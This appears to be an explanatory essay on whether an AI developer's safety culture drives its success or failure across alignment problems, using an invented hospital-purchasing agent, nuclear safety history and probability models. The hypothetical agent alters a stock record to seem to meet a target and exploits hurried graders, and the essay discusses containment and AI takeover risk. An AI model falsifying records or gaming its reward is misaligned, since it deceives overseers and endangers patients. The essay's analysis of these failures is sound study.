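# Developer competence and safety culture as a common cause of success or failure across AI alignment problems

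## The claim that one developer's quality links all its alignment problems

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. It involves several quite different technical problems, and the company that builds a system usually has to handle all of them itself. One claim is that the company's competence and attitude to safety affect its work on every problem, so it tends to do well on all of them or badly on all of them.

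Take an invented company, Larkfield, that builds an AI agent to run purchasing for a chain of hospitals. Larkfield faces five tasks, the alignment subproblems:

- Specifying the intended behaviour. Larkfield's staff write rules telling the agent to cut costs and never let a ward run short. They leave out what it should do when a supplier lies about a delivery date.
- Training the behaviour in. The agent earns a reward for each purchase that human graders approve, and the graders, who have ninety seconds per case, approve whatever looks tidy.
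- Making the behaviour hold in new situations. All the training cases come from ordinary weeks. Nobody has tried the agent on a strike or an epidemic.
- Detecting misalignment, which means finding out whether the agent pursues something other than what Larkfield intended. In one test run the agent altered a stock record so that it appeared to meet a target. An engineer noted this, could not reproduce it and moved on.
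- Containing and monitoring a system that the company does not yet trust. The agent's test environment should have no route to real suppliers. It has one, and the request to close it is four months old.

The agent goes live, orders badly during an epidemic, and an inquiry finds all five gaps. One explanation is separate bad luck: each problem is hard, each had its own team, and Larkfield happened to fail at all five. The other is that a single failing at Larkfield caused all five gaps. In several cases, somebody there knew about the gap or could easily have known, and the company put the launch date first. The gaps alone fit both explanations, but they imply different things about the parts of Larkfield that nobody has inspected yet. Those parts are probably about as good as any other company's if the cause was bad luck, and probably bad too if it was a shared failing.

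### Four properties of a developer

The phrase "Larkfield's failing" needs a definite meaning. Institutional quality is a developer's combined level of four properties, each consisting of behaviour an observer could watch for.

Rigor is the habit of checking work, following up anomalies and recording assumptions. If Larkfield had been rigorous, it would have kept the engineer investigating that altered stock record until she could explain it. Security mindset is the practice of asking how a system could fail under pressure and building it to depend on few assumptions. An engineer with this habit closes the agent's open route to suppliers instead of estimating whether the agent would ever use it, so Larkfield's safety no longer depends on a guess about the agent.

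Willingness to delay means being ready to stop or postpone training or release even at a serious loss. Larkfield would have shown it by moving the launch and paying the hospitals the contractual penalty. Internal safety authority is the power of safety staff to change or halt work, not just advise on it. If Larkfield's head of safety had had this authority, her refusal to sign would have stopped the launch, whatever the sales director thought.

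A developer can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a company may check its work very well but give nobody the power to act on the problems its checkers find. "Institutional quality" is therefore a convenient term for several properties, and whether they rise and fall together is an empirical question.

### Safety culture

The nuclear industry arrived at a similar idea after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the accident that year and called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures. *Safety Culture* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2017) recounts that the panel at first strongly emphasized operators' violations of procedures. By 1992 it had learned that the plant's chief engineer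 had approved some of these supposed violations, and that no procedure had existed for other actions. The remaining causes were spread across the Soviet nuclear enterprise. Designers, builders, operators and regulators communicated badly, lessons from earlier incidents did not reach the people who needed them, and responsibilities were unclear.

The panel's reports of the 1980s used the term "safety culture" without settling its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance calls for. A later IAEA leaflet keeps the definition but drops the reference to nuclear plants, so that it covers protection and safety issues in general. The important word is "priority", since safety culture consists of the shared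 priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats hazards when safety conflicts with other goals.

All four properties have counterparts in the 1991 document. The IAEA wants managers to insist on rigorous work, staff to ask what could go wrong before they begin a task, and operating companies to declare that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary. It also wants large organisations to have independent units that monitor safety and report to senior management. This last requirement is weaker than internal safety authority, because senior management can still overrule those units.

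### One cause, many safeguards

Two results are correlated if learning one changes the odds of the other, and independent if it doesn't. One source of correlation is a common cause, a single condition that raises or lowers the chance of success on several problems at once. Failures can also cause each other directly. If Larkfield's testers check the agent against the written rules, a gap in the rules becomes a gap in the tests, and this would happen even in an excellent company. In principle, comparing developers of equal quality can distinguish the two explanations. If institutional quality is the common cause, the correlation should largely vanish among these developers, because quality no longer varies. A correlation caused by a direct link from rules to tests would remain.

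The psychologist James Reason gives the clearest explanation of how culture could affect many separate pieces of engineering. Dangerous industries rely on defence in depth, which means having several protections, any one of which should prevent harm if the others fail. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) compares these protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move about. Accidents are rare because they require a path through every slice at once. But the protections are spread throughout the organisation, and he argues that only something equally widespread could weaken them all, and proposes culture as the likely cause.

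Reason describes three ways a poor culture causes harm. Front-line staff make more errors and break more rules, because training and working conditions are bad and everyone understands that production comes first. Inadequate equipment or careless maintenance creates longer-lasting holes. The third way, which he considers the most insidious, is that managers leave known holes open. His example is Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. Its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings, and the group treasurer later admitted that there was always something more pressing to do than balance the books. Larkfield's four-month-old request is another example of this third way.

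Culture could plausibly be a common cause of a developer's success or failure across alignment problems, but the claim that only culture reaches every part of a company is too strong. Money does too, and so does a technical method that several teams share. The argument doesn't establish how much of the correlation culture accounts for.

Correlation can make a good outcome more or less likely, depending on how the problems combine. In a conjunctive model, a good outcome requires success on every problem. Larkfield's rules have to be right, training has to instil them, and the behaviour has to survive an epidemic. For given odds on each problem, correlation makes a good outcome more likely, because more companies succeed on every problem when successes are concentrated in the same companies. With defence in depth, correlation makes a good outcome less likely, because a second protection is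 useful when the first fails, and correlated protections tend to fail together.

Alignment contains both structures. The first three subproblems are conjunctive, meaning that all of them must be solved. An agent with the right rules but the wrong training, for example, is misaligned. Containment is a backup for when the agent is misaligned. Detection is also a backup, but only if someone can act on the finding, so a company without internal safety authority may have one fewer layer of protection than it thinks.

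Engineers often estimate the combined risk by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of industrial disasters to AI and argue that this practice creates a false sense of control. They also object to the Swiss cheese model because it treats failure as random and because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The first objection fits the diagram better than Reason's use of it, since he introduced culture to explain why the holes line up. The second is harder to answer. Kroll and colleagues count alignment itself among the component-level approaches, and Larkfield could pass all five tests separately and still have an accident because of how the agent, the graders and the hospitals interact.

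### The developer, the industry and humanity

A common cause can lie in one developer, in the whole industry, or in humanity's general competence. If all AI companies hire from the same pool, train their systems in much the same way and fear losing the same race, they may all cut the same corners, in which case a hospital would gain nothing by avoiding Larkfield. A civilisation that handles pandemics badly may also handle AI badly, whichever company builds it. The claim about developer quality concerns individual developers and requires them to differ from one another. Evidence that the whole industry is poor at everything would not support it.

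In March 2011 the same tsunami struck two Japanese nuclear plants with different owners, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. The chairman of an investigation into the Fukushima disaster attributed its fundamental causes to obedience and reluctance to question authority in Japanese culture, and thought that with other Japanese in charge "the result may well have been the same". Yet Onagawa, the plant closest to the earthquake's epicentre, shut down all three of its reactors safely. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe how its owner, Tōhoku Electric, searched the literature and interviewed local people before construction, and concluded that tsunamis in the region averaged about 3 metres. The company then built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level, half a metre higher than the 14.3-metre wave that hit it in 2011.

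Both plants were in the same country, so national culture cannot fully explain their different outcomes, and the difference between the companies is the natural candidate. But this is only one pair of plants, and the margin was half a metre, so luck may have played a large part.

Quality might also depend more on professional groups within a company than on the company as a whole. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite studies in which professional groups had subcultures shaped more by the type of work they did than by the unit they belonged to. If AI companies are like that, Larkfield's security engineers may have more in common with security engineers elsewhere than with Larkfield's product team. Success would then cluster by profession, for example with strong containment and weak specification across many companies, and differences between developers would explain rather little.

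### Judging quality apart from results

The claim easily becomes impossible to refute if people judge a developer's quality by its outcomes. They might conclude that Larkfield's culture must have been poor because Larkfield failed, and that a rival's must have been good because the rival succeeded. Quality judged this way will always match outcomes, so the match is not evidence for the claim.

Serious authors come close to doing this. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident differed by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes most of the difference to safety culture. That may be right, but his figures don't measure any airline's culture. He credits culture with what aircraft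 and training do not obviously explain, and other factors, such as airports, weather or national regulators, could also explain it. Research on "high reliability organisations", firms and agencies that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, has a related problem. Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, finds it impossible to identify examples of them on which to test or refine the theory.

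To avoid circular reasoning, a developer's quality has to be observed separately from the outcomes it is meant to explain, and preferably before them. In 1991 the IAEA acknowledged that attitudes are intangible and proposed judging them by tangible signs, partly because it expected every organisation to say it already did what a safety culture requires. Some of these signs can be checked before anything goes wrong, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available, or how many repair orders are waiting. But the list also includes the number and severity of a plant's incidents, and using those to measure culture would make the argument circular again.

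For an AI developer, the useful signs would be dated records of anomalies that staff pursued or dropped, launches that managers rescheduled, and times when safety staff stopped something. Onagawa's history is good evidence in this respect because the height of the site was set decades before the tsunami. But people went looking for the reasons because the plant had survived.

Measuring safety culture separately can also miss problems. Reiman and Rollenhagen mention a study of an offshore drilling platform where a safety culture questionnaire from before an accident had not picked up the problems that investigators found afterwards. In AI, there has been little measurement of safety culture of any kind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments of leading AI companies as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on what models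 can do and tend to do, and comparatively rarely examined safety culture.

### What the claim predicts

If the claim is true, good results should cluster by developer. A company that specifies behaviour better than its rivals should also contain its systems better, more often than expected by chance. The clustering should be loose, because culture is one influence among many. Reiman and Rollenhagen warn against expecting culture to track safety when nobody has measured or controlled for the other influences. Clustering also wouldn't prove the claim, since a rich company can do better on all five subproblems just by hiring more people for each.

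If a developer's quality affects all its alignment problems, failure on one should be evidence of failure on others. Brundage and colleagues reason this way when they advise auditors to focus on the company as a whole. In their view, a missing policy on internal use of AI systems, or staff who describe corner-cutting in interviews, may provide vital clues to gaps in the technical safeguards. Success is weaker evidence. They warn that an auditor can find a company's flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier internal system, which would be unlikely if quality were uniform within a company. An anomaly that Larkfield failed to follow up should therefore lower confidence in its containment more than a well-organized rulebook should raise it.

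Institutional reform should reduce several problems at once. If Larkfield gives its head of safety the power to halt a launch, testing, containment and training should all improve without any new technique. A better method of grading purchases would improve training but leave the route to suppliers open. Reason holds that managers can build a safety culture from ordinary practices, and cites British Airways, which assured its crews that they would not normally face discipline for reporting incidents. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

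Those figures are encouraging, but they come from one airline, with no comparison. They are also a single total, so they can't show whether different kinds of hazard declined together, which is what matters for a common cause. A company that chooses to reform may also have been improving already. Reforms that a regulator imposes on good and bad companies alike would be a much better test.

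## The arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, where Nate Soares is his colleague. Both expect advanced AI to end in disaster, partly because of the poor quality of the institutions building it. Neither fully states the claim that a developer's competence and safety culture affect its success across many alignment problems. Yudkowsky describes what a good developer would look like. Soares explains why success on one problem should raise hopes for the others, but he is writing about humanity as a whole rather than a single company.

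### What a good project would need

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* is Yudkowsky's answer to an AI researcher who asked him to list the qualities of a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wrote it in November 2017, when he thought no good project existed. The researcher wanted to know what would count as minimal, adequate and good performance. Yudkowsky tends to see only adequate and inadequate, but he gave a scale of token, improving and adequate, with higher grades for some dimensions.

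| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment | Everyone up to the board understands the difficulty and danger |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery unpublished, at some personal cost | An approved closed group keeps its work secret | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only people who need information get it |
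| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Encryption and nondisclosure agreements would defeat an amateur thief | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders and staff explicitly want a good future for everyone | They have an explicit long-run goal of this kind, and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
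| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI won't automatically obey them | The safety group's work is neither obvious nor wrong | A technical lead with full security mindset has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | It can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | It has a two-year lead over everyone else |

This list is wider than the four properties that make up institutional quality. Alignment mindset includes security mindset and much of rigor, and trustworthy command resembles internal safety authority. Resources matter to Yudkowsky because a careful project needs a lead over careless ones so that it has time to delay. Operational security is partly a result of good management, so it belongs with the outcomes rather than the measures of quality.

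Yudkowsky is demanding about closure and operational security because he expects a period of at least a year in which the project has an AGI that it can't yet use safely. During that period, anybody who got hold of the code could strip out the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project's own leaders would already have the code, so one bad decision by them could undo good work on every technical problem. His example of a leader who fails even the token grade for trustworthy command is Google co-founder Larry Page, who by Yudkowsky's account expects AGI to be friendly automatically and might object that aligning it would keep it in chains. In a project Yudkowsky would call adequate, the board wouldn't mind if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to publish the system.

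Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest dimension to obtain. At the token grade, a company has hired people who at least pretend to do technical work on alignment. At the improving grade, its leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. Everyone at an adequate project understands that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it, and expects the work to be terribly hard and dangerous. Its technical lead has already shown that they can invent deep safety measures. The project aims for the least powerful system that would do the job. It has also written down the assumptions on which its safety depends as plain statements of fact, and somebody monitors whether they hold. For Larkfield, one such statement would be that the agent will only ever encounter ordinary weeks.

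Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the six dimensions are correlated, and some of his judgments suggest they aren't. In 2017 he thought OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research than DeepMind but was further behind on several dimensions. He also placed both companies at the very bottom for alignment mindset. If every developer is at the bottom on the most important quality, we can't learn much about its effects by comparing developers.

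His remark about mergers may be more useful. If a project that screens all its staff merges with one that relies on nondisclosure agreements, the combined project includes unscreened staff, so it is only as secure as the weaker partner. The same could be true within a company, where one careless team can ruin the containment that every other team relies on. If so, a company's worst department would predict its results better than its average department would.

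### Why an adviser can't repair a project

Yudkowsky thinks Larkfield would not improve by hiring a respected expert to advise its head of engineering. He gives his reasons in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from 2017. In it, Amber has invested in a start-up that is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The head of the project, Mr Topaz, isn't worried that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, because he reasons that his engineers won't program them to do that. When Amber suggests a special adviser on robustness, Coral, a computer security professional, tells her the project is probably beyond repair.

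Coral's first reason is that engineers can't add security at the end. An attacker can exploit whatever the system exposes, then whatever those parts interact with, and so on. Making the system robust therefore affects many ordinary decisions, often by adding development time or ruling out features. Coral's "very, very optimistic" minimum for a new kind of system is two extra years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. An adviser has to win an argument over each of these decisions with limited goodwill, and a boss who dislikes the advice will negotiate for less of it. Coral wants the person with security mindset to be at least a co-founder whom the other founders trust.

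Topaz could in principle appoint such a person, but Yudkowsky doubts that Topaz could identify one. He takes this point from the start-up investor Paul Graham: people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack the taste to tell who has it. If Samsung tried to hire its own Steve Jobs, it would end up with somebody in a suit who was good at imitating him. Likewise, a leader without security mindset will hire someone who merely talks soberly about risk and safety.

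The evidence for this is weak. Coral points to websites that require capital letters and numbers in passwords. She says the rule looks silly to experts but impresses customers and investors, and she infers that nobody near these companies had both the knowledge to see the mistake and the status to tell the chief executive. But a site may have the rule because software can check for a number more easily than it can measure how guessable a password is.

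Companies also hire lawyers and doctors whose skill their managers can't judge, relying on qualifications, track records and other experts' opinions. Coral herself imagines a rival drone project whose leader is backed by Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist. Alignment has fewer of these aids. *Playing in the dark*, an essay that compares AI safety to American planning in the Vietnam War, argues that the field can't reliably measure progress towards its real goal, so apparent success is weak evidence of skill. The planners' casualty statistics and kill ratios improved while the United States was losing the war.

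Yudkowsky's solution in 2017 to the difficulty of recognising skill was that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This is awkward for his argument, because an outsider has no obvious way to check the recommendation.

If Coral is right, a company's failings would spread and persist, because a leader who neglects security in one part of the product would neglect it in others, and couldn't fix the problem by hiring because he would pick the wrong people. Skill and authority would each achieve little without the other. All four properties would have to be present together, and a company with three of them might do hardly better than a company with one.

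In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris is more hopeful about staff with little power. He works at Redwood Research, an organisation that develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He imagines a careless AI company where ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing budget, and their colleagues will reverse any measure that makes other people's work harder. He thinks the ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they chose methods whose complexity only their own team had to handle.

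Several commenters disagreed. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost nothing useful can be done without interfering with everybody else's work, but allowed that the ten might manage to monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. A small team can review what an agent did without much help, but it can't change how another team trains the agent. A company whose safety team has little authority might therefore have decent monitoring and terrible training, so these two would not fail together.

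### Soares on humanity's competence

In 2022 Soares set out a rough model of why he put the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. In his model, many things have to go right to avoid ruin. A workable strategy has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have time to carry it out without governments getting in the way. The people working on alignment must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Their organisation's bureaucracy must tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great social and time pressure. Somebody has to notice the warning signs, and may need a lot of influence to get anyone to act. The team must also stay together and not leak its technology.

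Soares agrees that the chances of solving each of these problems should not simply be multiplied, because they are correlated. Being able to solve one is evidence of being able to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He finds little comfort in this, because he thinks the shared factor is humanity's general competence, which he considers low. His main example is the American federal government's response to Covid, which in his account included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He adds that technical people and policy people can each see that the work in their own field is going badly, but imagine that the other field is doing well.

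Soares's list may overstate how many things must all go right for alignment to succeed. Christiano notes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there can be several hopes for alignment, any one of which could be enough. Soares accepts that some of his conditions trade off, so a sufficiently good technical solution might make up for a badly functioning team.

Soares's correlation is about humanity as a whole, so extending it to a single developer requires a separate argument. The correlation holds between problems across possible futures, because people solve most of the problems in futures where they turn out to be competent and few in the others. The claim about developers requires that companies differ within the same future and that each company's strengths carry over from one problem to another. Covid is evidence about governments and has almost no bearing on either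 condition.

Some items on his list do depend on how a single company works: whether its bureaucracy can spot a fake solution, whether staff notice warnings and whether anyone listens to them. But whether a workable strategy exists and how governments behave are the same for every developer, however well run.

### How the four properties would affect the five subproblems

Larkfield's purchasing agent shows how a developer's quality could reach each of its alignment problems, and where the connection is weak.

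Rigor could help with all five. Staff who tested the rules on old disputes would find that the rules don't cover a supplier who lies. If they slowly regraded a sample of purchases, they would learn that the graders reward tidiness. If they wrote down that all the training cases came from ordinary weeks, somebody would have a warning when an epidemic began. Investigating the altered stock record would help with detection, and a simple check of the test environment would reveal the route to suppliers.

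But people need something to check against, and in new situations they may not have it. Christiano wrote in 2022 that questions about how trained systems generalise were subtle, and that researchers could learn a lot about them in advance but mostly didn't know the answers yet. If so, Larkfield could examine every training case and still not know what its agent would do in an epidemic. By being rigorous, the company would learn how little it knew, but that would help only if it were willing to wait. Specification poses a similar problem. Engineers of highly reliable equipment start from an exact account of what the product must do. Larkfield could write one for a stock sensor, but it wants an agent because hospitals face situations nobody has foreseen.

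Security mindset differs from rigor in that it removes assumptions instead of checking them. Yudkowsky explains the difference in an earlier dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An ordinarily careful programmer who fears that an attacker will read the password file encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would add little, because an attacker who can read the whole disk gets all seven. Someone with security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. This removes the assumption that nobody will read the file.

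Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. He argues that developers should build a system to wait for the operator's approval before using a new ability, rather than rely on the operator to notice a dangerous one and press a stop button in time. At Larkfield, this would mean letting the agent make only approved kinds of purchase. That would contain the agent well and make it less important to predict its behaviour in an epidemic. However, an agent that waits for approval during an epidemic may leave a ward short of supplies.

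The same habit would lead Larkfield's staff to ask which purchases could satisfy the rules and still harm a hospital, and to treat the altered stock record as a fault worth removing even though it did no damage. The habit helps less with training. Programmers could stop storing passwords because mathematicians had already invented a way to scramble them, but nobody has an equivalent for training. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, agrees that there is probably no reward we would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI pursue as hard as possible. Larkfield's staff can therefore know that the agent will exploit the graders and still have no way to build a reward that prevents it.

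If Larkfield were willing to delay, it would have time to rewrite the rules, let graders spend ten minutes on each case, simulate an epidemic, reproduce the anomaly and close the route to suppliers. But the extra time would help only if its staff knew how to use it. Delay also depends on money and on how close the competition is, so a rich company with a long lead may look patient without having a better culture. Amber hopes that good practice might make careful projects faster than careless ones. Coral replies that anybody with the same tools could drop the precautions and go faster still.

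Internal safety authority most clearly affects detection and containment. Larkfield's head of safety could stop the launch until somebody explained the stock record, have the open route closed that afternoon, and insist on an epidemic test. She would have less influence on specification and training, because product teams make thousands of small choices about them every day, and a veto is poorly suited to improving those choices. Her authority also wouldn't help with a danger she couldn't recognise.

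The mechanism is therefore most convincing for containment and for acting on warnings, where companies often know what to do and fail to do it. It is least convincing for behaviour in new situations, where good and bad companies may be equally ignorant. If so, a developer's record on containment should predict how it handles warnings better than it predicts how its systems generalise.

### Whether the skill is rare, and whether it transfers

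A reader of the dialogues who had recently taken a computer security class objected that Yudkowsky treats security mindset as something people either have or lack. Exam scores in the class had one peak, but should have had two if students divided that way. The reader blamed poor security more on incentives than on a lack of talent. One former employer suffered a serious data breach and paid for expensive consultants, but hired no security team and gave its engineers no regular training. At another, with a security team, an engineer used the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe one, a mistake that a simple search of the code would have found.

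One exam isn't much evidence, since it tests what the teacher could teach and the students had chosen the class. Yudkowsky also concedes part of the point in the earlier dialogue, where Coral compares security mindset to programming, which comes easily to some five-year-olds and improves with practice.

The claim about developers can hold under either answer. If the skill comes in degrees and people can learn it, it would still work as a common cause, because companies would have different amounts of it and reform could increase it. Coral's despair about Topaz is harder to defend in that case, because a leader with a little of the skill could recognise somebody with more and learn from them.

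A stronger objection is that competence may be specific to a field. Some of the evidence comes from Yudkowsky himself. Topaz has made significant advances in drone technology, and Coral says that security mindset is distinct from general intelligence and programming ability. If a brilliant engineer like Topaz can be hopeless at security, a company that is brilliant at containment, which is largely computer security, could be hopeless at training.

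Machine learning also differs from the fields that Yudkowsky draws on. Engineers can swap nearby layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance, and can often double a network's size without trouble, but they would not treat a rocket or a cipher that way. In computer security, attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time faces no such attackers.

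Yudkowsky answers that the search matters more than the attacker, because any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes will find odd states that its designers never imagined, whether or not anyone is hostile. Training is such a process, and Larkfield's agent learned that tidy purchases win approval without any attacker being involved. This is a good reason to think that training needs security mindset, but it gives no reason to think that a company that applies security mindset to its networks will also apply it to training.

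This objection applies less to a company's willingness to delay and the authority it gives its safety staff, because these aren't technical skills. A company that can postpone a launch over a leak can also postpone it over a bad test result. Even if competence doesn't transfer, a company's results on different alignment problems could still be correlated because of what it allows its staff to do, though differences in ability between its teams would weaken the correlation.

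### If technical difficulty dominates

Differences between companies would matter little if alignment were impossible or easy. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying that it is impossible with current techniques. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI development as closer to alchemy than science. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without a catastrophe.

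Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that even if success were remotely possible, an AI company with today's level of competence and seriousness would almost certainly fail. They add that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless". On this view, better institutions might decide to stop, but differences in quality between developers would not let one build a superintelligence safely while another failed.

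Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the difficulty is much less certain. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he considers it plausible that aligning AI of roughly human ability will be easy or even trivial, and also plausible that it will be extremely hard. He expects even the best AI labs to have many incompetent or reckless people and fallible safety measures. But he thinks flawed measures may still help, and he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows.

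Karnofsky thinks every bit of improvement helps. He rejects the idea that humanity is in Topaz's position, so far from success that ordinary improvements barely change the odds. A developer's quality would matter most in the situation he describes, because careful companies could succeed where careless ones fail. But he also gives luck a large role, which would weaken the relationship between quality and results.

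Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the science, so he puts more weight on institutions. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures, but companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it before it's too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, developers will differ mainly in whether they learn from failures they could ignore, which depends on their rigor and willingness to delay.

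He also describes a connection between problems that doesn't depend on institutions. Developers who can't tell when an AI is deceiving them won't notice its other faults, but solving that problem would let them study the rest. If only one of two equally careful companies found a way to detect deception, it could solve most of its problems while the other solved almost none.

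## Probability models with a shared institutional cause

Simple probability models can show how much a developer's quality would matter if it affected every alignment subproblem, but not whether it does. The figures for AI developers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a company's chance of solving any of the five subproblems.

### Careful and careless developers

Suppose Larkfield has a 60% chance of success on each of its five subproblems. If the results are independent, its chance of succeeding on all five is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%.

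Now suppose that half of all developers are careful, with a 90% chance of success on each subproblem, and half are careless, with a 30% chance. An outsider who can't tell which type Larkfield is should still give it a 60% chance on each subproblem, the average of the two. But its chance of succeeding on all five is now 29.6%, the average of 59% for careful developers (0.9⁵) and 0.2% for careless ones (0.3⁵).

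Developers solve three subproblems on average in both cases, but the spread is wider with two types. With independent results, 35% of developers solve exactly three. With two types, only 10% do, and nearly three-quarters solve at least four or at most one.

Statisticians measure this clustering with a correlation, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always match. In this model, the correlation between any two subproblems is the variance of the success chance across developers, divided by 0.6 × 0.4. Each type's success chance is 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09, and the correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

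The correlation depends on the square of the gap between the two types of developer, so a modest difference in quality has little effect. If careful developers had a 70% chance of solving each subproblem and careless ones 50%, the correlation would be only 0.04, and the chance of solving all five would be 10.0%, only slightly higher than if the results were independent.

### What one result reveals about the next

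In the original model, with chances of 90% and 30%, one observed success raises the chance of success on the next subproblem from 60% to 75%, and one failure lowers it to 37.5%. These changes occur because the result is evidence about whether Larkfield is careful. A success raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 75%, and a failure lowers that chance to 12.5%.

Failure is stronger evidence than success in this model only because it is rarer. This agrees with the advice that Brundage and colleagues give to auditors. If careful developers succeeded 70% of the time and careless ones 10%, a success would raise the chance of another success from 40% to 62.5%, while a failure would lower it only to 25%. Anyone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that AI companies fail at most of this work should therefore learn more from a success than from another failure.

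The model also shows why reforming a careless developer might help more than giving it a new technique. A perfect solution to one subproblem would raise the developer's chance of solving all five from 0.2% to 0.8%, while becoming careful would raise it to 59%.

### When one protection is enough

Correlation makes defence in depth less reliable. Suppose Larkfield has five protections, each with a 60% chance of working, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If they are independent, all five fail 1.0% of the time. If half of developers are careful and half are careless, all five fail 8.4% of the time. Almost all of this risk comes from the careless developers, whose protections all fail together 17% of the time.

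Alignment contains both structures, so the overall effect of correlation depends on how they fit together. Suppose harm occurs only if Larkfield fails at one or more of specification, training and new situations, and also fails at both detection and containment. The chance of harm is then 12.5% with independent results and 24.0% with two types of developer. But containment may work only when somebody has detected a problem, in which case both must succeed to prevent harm from a misaligned agent. The chance of harm is then 50.2% with independent results and 46.8% with two types of developer, so correlation slightly reduces it.

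A shared cause raises Larkfield's risk of failure if it has two backups that would each be enough alone, and slightly lowers that risk if it has one backup that needs both of its parts to work.

### Soares's limit

Soares argues that listing more problems can't push his estimate of humanity's chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about its competence. The two-type model gives a 50% chance that the developer is careful, so his minimum would be 50%. But the model's chance of solving all 20 subproblems is only 6.1%, because even a careful developer with a 90% chance on each problem solves all 20 only 12% of the time. Soares is right that correlation helps very much, since the chance would be 0.004% if the results were independent.

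As the list of problems grows, the chance of solving all of them falls towards the proportion of developers who never fail. If careful developers succeeded 99% of the time on each problem, the chance of solving all 20 would be 41%, and at 99.9% it would be 49%. Soares's limit therefore holds only if careful developers almost never fail, and the longer the list, the rarer their failures must be. With 200 problems and a 99% success rate on each, the chance would be about 7%.

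Soares could reply that by competence he means being able to solve whatever problems arise. The limit would then hold by definition, but each new problem would be a reason to think such competence less likely. He would have a better defence if any developer that could solve the hardest problem could also solve all the easier ones. Adding 19 easier problems to a hard one would then not reduce the chance of success. Real problems probably fit this pattern only partly, since a competent company can still make a mistake on something easy.

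### Degrees of quality and difficulty

Real developers don't come in two types, and real problems aren't equally hard. A common way to allow for this is the logistic formula:

P(success on problem i) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q − dᵢ)))

Here q is the developer's quality, dᵢ is the difficulty of problem i on the same scale, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A developer whose quality equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Each extra unit of quality multiplies the odds of success by e. The table shows results for five equally hard problems whose outcomes are independent once quality is fixed.

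| Quality minus difficulty | Chance on each problem | Chance on all five |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | about 1 in 530 million |
| −3 | 4.7% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |

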